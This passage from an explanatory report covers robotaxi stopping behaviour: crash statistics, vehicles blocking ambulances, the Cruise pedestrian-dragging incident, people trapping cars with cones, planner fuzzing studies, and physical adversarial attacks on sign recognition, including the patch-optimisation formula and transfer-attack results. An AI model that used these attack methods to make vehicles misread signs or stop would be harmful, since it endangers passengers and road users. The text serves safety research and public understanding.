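The most obvious danger of stopping is being hit from behind. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) sorted 322 crashes involving automated vehicles by what happened just before impact. In 105 of them, or 33%, one vehicle ran into the back of another that had stopped. In another 11%, the vehicle in front was slowing down. Rear-end crashes of all kinds made up 59%.

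These shares don't show that automated cars stop too much, since human drivers also hit stopped cars often. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared reports on driverless cars with police-reported crashes among human drivers from 2021 to 2024. Every rear-end crash between two cars has one that strikes and one that is struck, so the ratio of striking to struck cars is 1 for human drivers overall. In the more serious crashes, driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times that another vehicle ran into them (a ratio of 0.121, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.23).

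A ratio that low may mean that driverless cars are good at not hitting the car ahead, that they brake in ways that surprise the driver behind, or some of both. Jang tested the second explanation by checking what share of the struck cars were standing still. It was 52% for driverless cars and 65% for human-driven ones, and Jang concluded that the data don't support that explanation. But this is a weak test for sudden braking, because a car that brakes hard and gets hit a second later is usually still moving. Needless braking could therefore lower the share of struck cars that are stationary.

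In other kinds of crash, driverless cars were stationary far more often than human-driven ones. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, 65% of the driverless cars were stationary at impact, against 6% of the human-driven cars in the same position. When one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42% and 5%. Some of the stationary cars had probably stopped to avoid the crash and others may have been in the way, but the figures don't show how many were in each group.

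How hard a car brakes matters more to the driver behind than whether it ends up stationary. Research cited in the Cruise filing suggests that most drivers respond within 1.5 seconds to an obvious hazard straight ahead. Suppose a driver is following 15 metres behind a robotaxi at 30 mph and takes 1.5 seconds to respond. If the robotaxi brakes at 7 metres per second squared and the driver then brakes equally hard, the driver would need a gap of 20 metres to avoid a collision, and so hits the robotaxi. If the robotaxi brakes at 3 metres per second squared and the driver still brakes at 7, a gap of about 6 metres is enough. A robotaxi that registers uncertainty early and slows gently is therefore much safer than one that registers it late and has to brake hard.

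NHTSA's *PE22014 Close Resume* (2024), which covers both hard braking and immobilisation in Cruise's robotaxis, supports this distinction. The agency analysed 7,632 hard-braking events and found that the cars had contributed to ten crashes, or about one for every 760 events. It counted all braking above certain thresholds, including braking that may have been necessary. Four of the crashes involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or pedestrian, and caused an injury. None of the immobilisations the agency reviewed had led to a crash or an injury.

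The investigation began with three crashes in which a Cruise car had braked hard because another road user was approaching quickly from behind, according to NHTSA's record of the recall. Braking is usually the worst response to a fast vehicle behind. According to the recall notice, the software could wrongly predict the path of someone following closely, which partly explains the braking. If the software wrongly predicts that a motorcyclist will swerve in front, braking seems sensible, but it closes the gap to the motorcyclist, who is still behind. All three cars crashed despite having a human safety driver at the wheel. Cruise fixed the software and recalled it in August 2024, though it disagreed that a recall was necessary, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

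Robotaxis from Zoox, which Amazon owns, had a similar fault. NHTSA's *PE24015 Close Resume* (2025) links needless hard braking to four collisions, all involving vulnerable road users and three causing injuries. According to NHTSA's recall notice, which covered 258 vehicles, the braking could happen when a motorcyclist came up fast from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk.

There is therefore a good case for stopping when the car can do so gently on a slow street. Such a stop usually delays other people, while driving into a trench or a road crew can kill someone. But according to NHTSA's Cruise summary, the risk from an immobilised car depends on its location and on how visible its hazard lights make it. The agency's count covers only crashes and injuries, so it would not include a delayed ambulance.

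### Ambulances and fire engines

During the San Francisco outage, at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. City staff also had trouble reaching Waymo and once waited almost an hour for a response. Mayor Daniel Lurie told reporters that he called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road.

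In its more limited filing, Waymo wrote that it could not speculate about what first responders had experienced, and that it knew of two cars they had moved by hand. The two accounts are compatible, because a crew can be delayed for a long time behind a car that nobody moves by hand.

Three blocked emergency vehicles for 1,593 long stops is about one in 530. The true rate during the blackout may be higher, since three is a minimum, but the rate on an ordinary day is probably lower, because a blackout fills the streets with emergency vehicles and traffic jams. The figure is still useful for setting the threshold. If delaying an ambulance does 500 units of harm on the scale used above, a one-in-530 chance adds about 1 unit to the expected harm of each long stop. On the quiet street, that doubles S from 1 to 2 and raises the threshold from 1% to 2%. A car that ignores emergency access will therefore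 stop somewhat too readily and stay stopped somewhat too long.

Robotaxis have also blocked emergency crews when there was no blackout. After a fatal shooting at a bar in Austin, one froze in front of an ambulance on its way to the victims, and a police officer had to drive the robotaxi out of the way, according to HotHardware's *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*. In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, some by driving into active emergency scenes and others by blocking the way to them. The agency rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and told the companies to fix the problem immediately. The letter doesn't include a count of incidents, so it doesn't show whether the rate per mile was rising or there were just more robotaxis.

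Police officers and firefighters can move some cars themselves, but San Francisco officials told the March hearing that this was not first responders' job, and Waymo's representatives agreed that the company relied on them too much. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, who wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Koopman worries most about an earthquake, which could block roads, cut communications and injure many people at once. More remote staff would help little if the cars could not contact them, so each car would also need a way to get out of the way safely without their advice.

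### The pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

Pulling over can be dangerous too. On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath. The timeline below comes from Koopman's paper and the engineering firm Exponent's analysis in Cruise's filing. It counts from when the robotaxi hit her.

| Time | What happened |
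|---|---|
| −2.9 s | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car while it is still moving |
| 5.8 s | Slipping wheels trigger a fault response, and the car begins to stop |
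| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

The robotaxi dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. Without the wheel slip, it might have continued for up to 30 metres.

Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault in the narrow sense. The car's response to a collision depended partly on where on the car the impact occurred, which the software inferred from the objects it had been tracking just before. The lidar could detect little of the pedestrian except a raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was designed to move to the outermost lane and stop there.

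The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its prior map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software ruled out stopping there and moved the car to find a better spot. Exponent identifies the misjudged impact as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor. Correcting either error would probably have kept the car in place.

Cruise's software responded wrongly because it misjudged the pedestrian's position. After a collision, it treated every object that was not a motor vehicle as a possible person, so classifying her correctly would not have changed its response. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but never tracked them.

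Koopman and Exponent disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided the first impact. Exponent's summary concludes that it might not have, even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with the pedestrian. Koopman, citing Exponent's calculations, writes that braking at the moment the pedestrian entered the lane would have avoided contact completely. Exponent does agree with Koopman that an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

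Koopman suspects that earlier criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic encouraged engineers to make them clear the lane quickly. He recommends a short wait for remote assistance after any collision, whatever the public pressure to keep traffic moving. The stopping rule supports this advice. If a 30-second wait on a street with a 25 mph limit is scored as a harm of 0.5, and driving over a trapped person as 1,000, the car should wait if there is more than a 0.05% chance that someone is underneath. No software could justify putting the chance below that just after the car has hit an unidentified object. The remote staff were connected within five seconds, and by Cruise's own account one of them had seen the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet.

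Waiting for help is useful only if the helpers then pass on what they know. The remote staff rated the crash a minor collision, and there is no sign that they called the emergency services, who heard about it from a bystander. By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In meetings with state and federal regulators that day, the company played or tried to play the full video over faulty internet connections but did not mention the dragging aloud. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and the company recalled 950 vehicles that November.

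## Blocking cars with cones, toy signs and other ordinary objects

A car that stops whenever its path might be unsafe is easy to stop on purpose. A person can do it by putting a cone in front of the car, which takes no knowledge of machine learning because the software is working as its engineers intended. It correctly detects the cone, treats it as part of a closure and stays out of the closed area. Standing at the front bumper also works, because the car must not drive at people. Computed patterns on signs, by contrast, make the software misread an object.

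Better perception would not help much, because a cone from a road crew looks the same as a cone from the boot of somebody's car. Human drivers have the same problem, but they can get out and move the cone. A robotaxi can only check again, with the same result while the cone is there, and then ask for remote assistance. A remote helper who can tell that there are no roadworks may suggest a path around one cone, but there is no path if cones or people surround the car.

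In 2017 the British artist James Bridle made a trap for self-driving cars by laying two rings of salt around a car as road markings, with a dashed line on the outside and a solid line on the inside. In many countries, drivers may cross such a pair of lines only from the dashed side, so a car that obeyed the markings strictly could drive into the circle and never leave. Bridle's video of the artwork doesn't show that the trap would hold a commercial robotaxi. A car whose planner adds up penalties would probably get out, provided its engineers made the penalty for waiting grow with time.

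### Cones in San Francisco and Denver

In July 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel posted a video encouraging people to put traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis. The group complained that the cars blocked buses and first responders and could not get tickets for moving violations, and that the companies refused to share incident data, according to SFist (2023). State regulators were due to vote on 13 July on whether to let both companies expand in the city.

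Waymo replied that the group's understanding of how its cars worked was "incorrect", and called the cones vandalism. Cruise did not dispute that the trick worked. It said that blocking its cars could cause congestion and interfered with free rides for late-night workers and meals for people who needed them. SFist noted the contradiction in blocking traffic to protest against cars that block traffic. It was also sceptical of the video at first, because the clips lasted two or three seconds, too short to prove that a cone had stopped a car.

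Waymo's denial looks doubtful, because Fortune (2024) later reported that the cones did make the cars stop, though it did not say how many stopped or for how long. Reports give two explanations for why a cone on the bonnet works. Cuthbertson, in *Man accused of 'trapping' Waymos and pelting them with eggs*, writes that the software treats the cone as a construction hazard that the car cannot pass. The cone moves with the car, so the car can't steer around it. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, suggests that the cone obstructs the cameras. Engineers would need to know which explanation is right to fix the problem, because if the cone blocks a camera, changing the software to ignore the cone would not restore the camera's view.

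The best-documented case is in Denver, where Waymo began its service in September 2026 and runs more than 100 cars. By late November the company had recorded about 30 incidents involving the same man. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) reports that he stops his Toyota in front of a Waymo, puts cones around it, throws eggs and then leaves. The Toyota would block a human driver too, but a human driver could move the cones once it had gone.

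The evidence includes a police report, photographs, video and a passenger's recording. The Toyota is registered to a company that leases cars to Lyft drivers, who compete with Waymo for passengers, but nobody has publicly identified the man or reported his motive.

### A child's sign in Atlanta and a T-shirt

The residents who blocked Waymos in Atlanta in May 2026 only wanted to keep them out. Empty cars had been driving into Battleview Drive, a dead-end street, turning round and driving out. One neighbour told local station WSB-TV that about 50 had come through between six and seven one morning. Parents worried about pets and about children getting on the school bus, and said Waymo had not answered them.

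One resident then put out a child's road sign, described by Carscoops as fluorescent green with a picture of a child crossing the road. It kept the cars out of the cul-de-sac, but they got stuck in the street trying to turn around. A neighbour gave the usual figure of eight stuck cars, but BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta*, citing CBS News, puts the number at a dozen or more. Residents' videos do show the stream of empty cars.

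Waymo said it had worked with its fleet partner to correct the routing. It did not explain what had sent the cars there, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street*, and its statement did not mention the sign. The software may have classified the sign as a child or simply as an obstacle in a narrow street. Either way, one car could probably have reversed out, but with several in a row, each car blocked the one ahead of it, as some did during the San Francisco power cut.

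In April 2024, an Instagram influencer in Los Angeles put on a shirt printed with a stop sign and stood at the edge of the road as Waymos approached, according to the Hungarian motoring site Vezess. The only evidence is a video. Even if the cars did stop, the shirt may not have been the reason, because a cautious car also slows for a person standing at the kerb. A fair test would repeat the scene many times with the same person in a plain shirt. Vezess also raises the concern that a shirt with a 90 km/h sign could make a car speed past a school. The video provides no evidence of that, and a car with a prior map already has the speed limit stored.

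### Searching for objects that stop a planner

Pranksters find these weaknesses by trying things on the street. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) present PlanFuzz, a program that searches systematically for harmless objects that make a car's planning software stop the car or give up a manoeuvre when the way is clear.

PlanFuzz first needs a definition of a wrong stop. A car should stop for a box in the middle of its lane, so a search that put boxes anywhere would mostly find correct behaviour. PlanFuzz therefore uses rules called planning invariants, one of which is that a car following a clear lane should keep going if every box is off the road. The program scatters objects at random, moves any that break the rules to the nearest allowed position, and runs the planner. It then measures how close the planner's code came to stopping the car and varies the arrangements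 that came closest.

The researchers tested three planners, from Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware. PlanFuzz found nine flaws, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware. Seven of the nine could stop the car permanently. The table gives some examples.

| Harmless object | Software | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes beside a narrow lane | Apollo and Autoware | Stops for good in an empty lane |
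| Bicycles parked near a four-way stop | Apollo | Waits for ever for the bicycles to go first |
| A pedestrian standing off the road at a junction with traffic lights | Apollo | Stops for good before the crossing |
| A car following close behind | Apollo | Never changes lane, so may never arrive |
| Cars driving in other lanes | Autoware | Makes an emergency stop |

The first flaw comes from a safety buffer. Apollo keeps a fixed distance from each obstacle and treats the lane as blocked if the remaining space is narrower than the car. With a box at each edge of the lane, the test is

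W − 2b < w

where W is the width of the lane, b is the buffer and w is the width of the car. In a 2.7-metre lane with a buffer of 0.4 metres, the remaining space is 1.9 metres. Apollo assumes that the car is 2.11 metres wide, so it stops, although the car would fit with almost 30 centimetres to spare on each side. In a 3.6-metre lane the remaining space is 2.8 metres and the car drives on. Autoware's buffer was 1.2 metres, which made the flaw possible on single-lane roads up to 4.35 metres wide.

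In simulation, an Autoware car stopped about 10 metres before two boxes and was still there half an hour later. Wan and colleagues also drove a real car by hand between a cardboard box and a bin in a car park, then ran Autoware on the recorded lidar data. It decided to stop in every frame. Although Autoware wasn't controlling the car, the result shows that the flaw is not just a product of the simulator.

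PlanFuzz needs the planner's source code, which developers have but outsiders usually don't. It found each flaw in 46 seconds on average, while a general-purpose testing program found none in 24 hours. An outsider might take much longer to find such a flaw, but would need only a few household objects to exploit it. The researchers warn that a forced stop could be especially harmful on a motorway exit ramp or outside a fire station.

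Only one of the nine flaws looked like a programming error. The others came from cautious settings, which are harder to correct because a smaller buffer leaves less room for errors in detecting a real obstacle. Wan and colleagues suggest adjusting the buffer to the car's speed. If Apollo cut it to 0.2 metres at walking pace, the narrow lane would have 2.3 metres left and the car could creep through.

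Later researchers have kept finding faults in Apollo. In *Natural Adversaries*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested Apollo 7.0 without using its source code. Their program rearranged bins, benches and trees in a simulated street, always within official placement guidelines, and got Apollo to break 15 of 24 traffic laws. In most cases the car hesitated or failed to proceed. The fault here was in perception, since Apollo sometimes mistook a bin for a pedestrian and waited for it. In one far more dangerous scenario, an arrangement of bins led it to read a red light as green.

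Some of the faults were not caused by the added objects. Sun and colleagues divided the laws into 82 specific violations, and Apollo committed an average of 7 with no objects added and about 20 with seven objects added.

*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran 20,635 tests on Apollo's planner and found 520 hazardous behaviours, which it traced to 15 root causes. It tested for dangerous planning in general, so its count is not comparable with PlanFuzz's nine flaws.

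These results come from open-source software and mostly from simulation, so they don't show how many such flaws Waymo's private planner has. Waymo's cars used to yield to anyone who reached a stop sign at the same moment, but Waymo has made them more assertive, and they now prioritize their own progress more often (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). That should make it harder for other drivers to take advantage of them, but it does little about a cone or a person directly in front, because the car still has good reason to stay stopped.

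### Passengers held in place

Blocking an empty car mostly wastes time and money. If the car has passengers, the person blocking it also decides when they can drive away.

In January 2026 a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo for six minutes and screamed at its three passengers for "giving money to a robot", according to SFist's summary of a New York Times report. One passenger, Doug Fulop, said they called Waymo's support staff, who told them to stay inside and had no way to override the car. It drove off once the man stepped far enough away. The police arrived later. Fulop stopped using Waymo at night and said the company's policy can't be for passengers "to be trapped there".

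Other passengers felt safer. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* reports that Jeff Hunley, who was riding in one of the egged cars, was "more shocked than scared". In Los Angeles, five people on e-bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo and tried to open the doors. He thought a human driver might have panicked and pressed him to hand over his wallet or phone, while the Waymo's cameras kept recording.

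The stopping rule helps show what a car should do in an attack. If hitting a person counts as a harm of 1,000 and an ordinary wait as 1, the car should stay put when the chance of hitting someone is above 0.1%. An attack on the passengers makes waiting much more harmful, and if that harm rises to 50, the threshold rises to 5%. While the attacker is leaning on the bonnet, the chance of hitting him is far above 5%, so the car should still wait. When he moves to the side, the chance might fall to 2%. A car that has recognised the attack should then leave at once, while one that treats him as an ordinary pedestrian would keep waiting. Recognising an attack would therefore let the car leave sooner, but it wouldn't justify driving through the attacker.

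### What the law covers

Waymo asked for criminal charges in seven of the Denver incidents. Deputy District Attorney Philip Reinert found that none were appropriate and called it a civil matter, according to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*. Matt Jablow, a spokesman for the office, said this was because "there was no damage".

Waymo disagrees, because it had to take the cars out of service and pay for cleaning. Tangermann puts the total cost at roughly $2,000, while Cuthbertson gives $800 to $2,000 for each car, which would be at least $5,600 for the seven incidents. Jason Dunn, a former US attorney for Colorado, argued that the losses probably qualify as criminal mischief, according to *Denver Vigilante Targets Waymo Robotaxis With Eggs And Cones*, Head Topics' summary of a Daily Mail story.

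The prosecutors have since softened their position. Jablow said the office was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the city attorney to find a legal way to stop the man. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that officials were still investigating on 3 December. But a law about damage fits the eggs better than the cones, which can hold up a car and its passengers without damaging the car.

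In August 2025, San Francisco prosecutors charged a man with four counts of vandalism over attacks on Waymo robotaxis. CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco* reports that the complaint accuses him of putting a cone on one car's sensors, but also of damaging tyres and a mirror and caving in the windscreen of a car with a passenger inside. Three of the counts allege damage of more than $400.

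According to Dodds, in *Waymo sues alleged vandals who attacked its San Francisco robotaxis*, Waymo also sued two people in 2024, one for allegedly slashing the tyres of 19 cars and the other for allegedly ramming a Waymo. It asked for about $271,000 in all, about three-quarters of it in punitive damages. Waymo would have little repair cost to claim from someone who only sets out cones.

Britain, where Waymo plans to start a London service, has written a specific offence. It builds on section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988, which already makes it a crime to put things on a road or interfere with a vehicle when the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. Section 54 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds a more serious offence with three conditions:

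- The person commits the existing offence.
- That conduct causes an authorised automated vehicle to commit a traffic infraction.
- The infraction kills or seriously injures someone else.

The new offence carries a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison. It does not extend to Scotland, and the official text marks it as not yet in force. It would cover someone who tricked a car into running a red light and killing a cyclist. A person who boxed in a robotaxi on a quiet street would not commit it if nobody was hurt, and prosecutors could use the existing offence only if the obstruction was obviously dangerous.

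## Altered and false road signs

A few stickers on a stop sign rarely confuse a human driver, but a neural network may classify the sign as a speed limit sign or miss it. It may also detect a stop sign where there is only a poster.

### How software computes a pattern

Engineers train a network by adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, until it makes few errors on a fixed set of images. A program that computes an adversarial pattern instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image until the network makes an error. For each pixel, it calculates whether a slightly lighter or darker value would bring the network closer to the wrong answer. It then makes all these small changes at once and repeats.

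In a digital image, changes too faint for people to notice are often enough. On a street they rarely work, because printers get colours slightly wrong, cameras blur fine detail, and the sign grows and tilts in the image as the car approaches. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, therefore searched for one pattern, confined to part of the sign, that works on average across many photographs. In slightly simplified notation, their program looks for the pattern δ that minimises

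λ ‖M·δ‖ + P(δ) + (1/N) Σᵢ J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y* )

Each xᵢ is one of N photographs of the sign from different distances and angles and in different light. The mask M is 1 where the pattern may cover the sign and 0 elsewhere, so M·δ is the part of the pattern on the sign. Tᵢ shifts and tilts that part to match the sign's position in photograph i. The network is f, the wrong label the attacker wants is y*, and J measures how far the network's output is from that label. ‖M·δ‖ is the size of the change, and λ sets how heavily the program penalises it. P(δ) penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce.

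The average in the last term makes the pattern work on a street. A common choice for J is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the wrong label. Suppose p is 99% for pattern A at one distance but only 2% at two others, while p is 60% for pattern B at all three. The average J is 2.6 for A and 0.5 for B, so the program chooses B, even though A works far better at one distance.

The calculation needs the network's weights, which carmakers keep secret. An outsider can instead compute the pattern using a public network, called a surrogate, and hope the car's network makes the same mistake. This method, called a transfer attack, sometimes works because networks trained on similar images often rely on similar features.

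### The dispute over stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues tested their patterns on two networks they had trained to classify road signs, one on American signs and the other mainly on German ones. They photographed altered stop signs from 15 positions, 1.5 to 12 metres away, and then filmed them from a car driving at up to 20 mph. The table shows how often the network classified a stop sign as the speed limit sign the researchers had chosen.

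| Alteration | Network | Fixed positions | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of these successes were narrow. From one position, the American network's confidence was 37% for the speed limit and 31% for the stop sign. The researchers had also cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled it. When they cropped at random, the stickers produced the chosen label about 70% of the time on the American network and 60% on the German one.

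Researchers disagreed over the cropping. A classifier labels an image already cropped to the sign, whereas a car needs a detector, which also has to find the sign in a whole street scene. In July 2017, the same month as the first version of the sticker study, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a moving camera would defeat such patterns. They computed patterns for 100 photographs of stop signs, printed them on ordinary paper and photographed the prints from two distances. With one type of pattern, the detector YOLO found 29% of the altered signs at half a metre, against 65% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres it found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the pattern had almost no effect.

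This evidence was weaker than the title suggests. The detector missed 72% of the unaltered signs at the longer distance, so a pattern could make little difference there. The team had also computed each pattern for a single view, without the averaging that Eykholt and colleagues used. But the comparison showed that a pattern computed for one view may fail at another distance.

In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) made a stronger case in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the sticker team's own videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. They argued that close cropping had removed most of the effects of distance and angle. A detector draws its own box around the sign, and the box is usually a little off, so a pattern would have to work wherever it fell inside the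 box. They found no evidence that such a pattern existed but did not claim it was impossible.

Two months later, Lu, Sibai and Fabry themselves fooled both detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), including with physical objects, although the changes had to be large. Eykholt's group extended its sticker attack to YOLO the same month in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017). In the fuller *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), YOLO v2 missed the stop sign in 85% of video frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. The group also reported early success with stickers that made YOLO detect objects that weren't there.

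The sceptics were therefore right about the 2017 stickers, but detectors turned out to be vulnerable too. Neither side had tested a car that acts on what it detects.

### Tape on a speed limit sign

The security firm McAfee also began with public networks. It altered a 35 mph sign so that one network classified it as 45 mph, and the same alteration fooled three other well-known networks. The firm then tested a closed commercial system, the Mobileye EyeQ3 camera in two 2016 Teslas.

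A piece of black tape on a 35 mph sign made a Tesla's camera read the limit as 85 mph, according to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*. The camera passed that limit to the cruise control, which accelerated the car by itself. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reports that both cars tested sped up by 50 mph, the difference between the two limits. At a moderate acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, gaining that much speed takes about 11 seconds and 300 metres. An attentive driver would have time to brake, but the test showed that a misread sign could change a production car's speed.

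The result was already out of date when McAfee published it in 2020, because Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016. Mobileye told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that autonomous vehicles would use crowd-sourced maps as well as sensing. Missy Cummings, then at Duke University, said the weakness was common to the systems behind self-driving cars. McAfee's test is weak evidence for so broad a claim, because it covered only two cars with the same camera.

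### Four production cars on a rooftop

The first large test of commercial systems came several years later. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four borrowed or rented cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They say the four were among these five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. To protect the manufacturers, they call the cars C1 to C4 and don't reveal which is which. All the systems they tested were driver-assistance systems.

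C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limits, and C2 both, so there are five functions to attack. Wang and colleagues chose three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between research networks: the Eykholt group's stickers (RP2), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). They rebuilt the attacks because none of the original teams had released their code, then computed each one on two surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate and function.

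The researchers tested stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. In each run, the car started about 50 metres from the sign and drove past it at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it or a speed limit after passing it, which is when the driver needs to see each one. They ran each combination three times. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

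| Attack | Transfer success in the original study | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Two combinations worked in all three runs, both against C2's stop-sign function, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original studies. FTE had the best published record and had fooled a commercial car in its original study, but it never worked here. A pattern that fools one production car every time may therefore have no effect on another, or even on another sign function in the same car.

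Each combination was run only three times, and an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. But if the attacks generally worked that well, 84 failures in 84 runs would almost never happen by chance.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by the five brands they tested, although they tested only one model each from four of those brands.

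The low speed may also have made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, and its software can detect the sign at any moment during that time. At 30 mph it has less than 4 seconds.

### How cars keep a sign in memory

A car with spatial memorisation remembers a detected sign until it passes the sign's position, however long that takes. This suits a speed limit, which applies only from the sign onwards. Ordinary tracking software typically remembers an object for at most three seconds after losing sight of it. To test for spatial memorisation, Wang and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 remembered the sign every time, while C1 never did.

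If a car stores a sign in memory after a single brief detection, an attack that hides a real sign has to work during almost the whole approach, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once.

Suppose a car approaches at 15 metres a second (about 34 mph), can normally detect the sign from 30 metres away, and stores it after half a second of detection. It covers 7.5 metres in each half-second, so it has four chances to store the sign. A hiding attack that works during the first three chances and fails during the last has a 75% success rate against the detector, yet the car still stores the sign. An appearing attack that works during only one of the four has a 25% success rate, but the car stores a sign that doesn't exist.

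If an attack has the same success rate f at each of four independent chances, a hiding attack succeeds overall with probability f⁴ and an appearing attack with probability 1 − (1 − f)⁴.

| Success rate at each chance | Hiding attack overall | Appearing attack overall |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 59% |
| 50% | 6% | 94% |
| 80% | 41% | 99.8% |
| 95% | 81% | Over 99.9% |

Researchers normally measure success rates over stretches of road, such as 0 to 5 metres from the sign and 5 to 10. Wang and colleagues' metric converts those rates into an overall result:

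Hiding = Πᵢ fᵢ^(d / nvt)

Appearing = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − fᵢ)^(d / nvt)

Here fᵢ is the share of frames in which the attack works on stretch i, and Π multiplies the terms for all n stretches. The car normally detects the sign from a distance d, travels at speed v and needs time t to store a sign. This gives it d / (vt) chances to store the sign, and dividing by n spreads them over the stretches. In the example, four chances spread over six stretches of 5 metres give an exponent of 30 / (6 × 15 × 0.5) = 0.67.

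At the rooftop speed of 5 mph, the car in the example would have about 27 chances to detect the sign instead of four. A hiding attack that works 95% of the time at each chance would then succeed in 25% of approaches, compared with 81% at the higher speed.

Wang and colleagues then measured the three hiding attacks again, this time on the research networks each was designed for. They averaged the new metric over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and a range of values for t.

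| Attack | Average over all frames | Worst stretch of road | Overall, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% at 5–10 m | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% at 5–10 m | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% at 15–20 m | 5.2% |

A hiding attack fails if it works poorly over even one stretch of road. FTE worked in about three-quarters of frames at 25 to 30 metres, but a car that remembers signs would almost certainly store the sign a moment later. When transferred to six other networks, the attacks had an average success rate of 39.1% by frames and 12.6% by the new metric.

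Appearing attacks did much better. When each version of SIB attacked the network it was designed for, the appearing version fooled the detector in only about a third as many frames as the hiding version, but by the new metric it succeeded 87.6% of the time, about twice as often. On other networks, the appearing version succeeded 64.2% of the time and the hiding version 12.4%.

The exact percentages depend on two uncertain assumptions. The first is the value of t. The cars stored a sign within one second, but the experiment couldn't determine the minimum time they needed, so Wang and colleagues averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second. In the example, a hiding attack with a 95% success rate at each chance would succeed in 90% of approaches if t were 1 second and in 13% if t were 0.05 seconds.

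The metric also treats the chances as independent, but they all share the same pattern, network and afternoon light. An attack that works at one moment is therefore more likely to work at the next, which would narrow the gap between hiding and appearing attacks.

Memory doesn't fully explain the rooftop results either, though Wang and colleagues suggest it may be a major reason why the attacks failed. All six attacks failed on C1, which doesn't keep stop signs in memory, and the only successes were against C2, which does. Differences between the cars' networks and the public surrogates are probably at least as important.

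### False signs that look like advertisements

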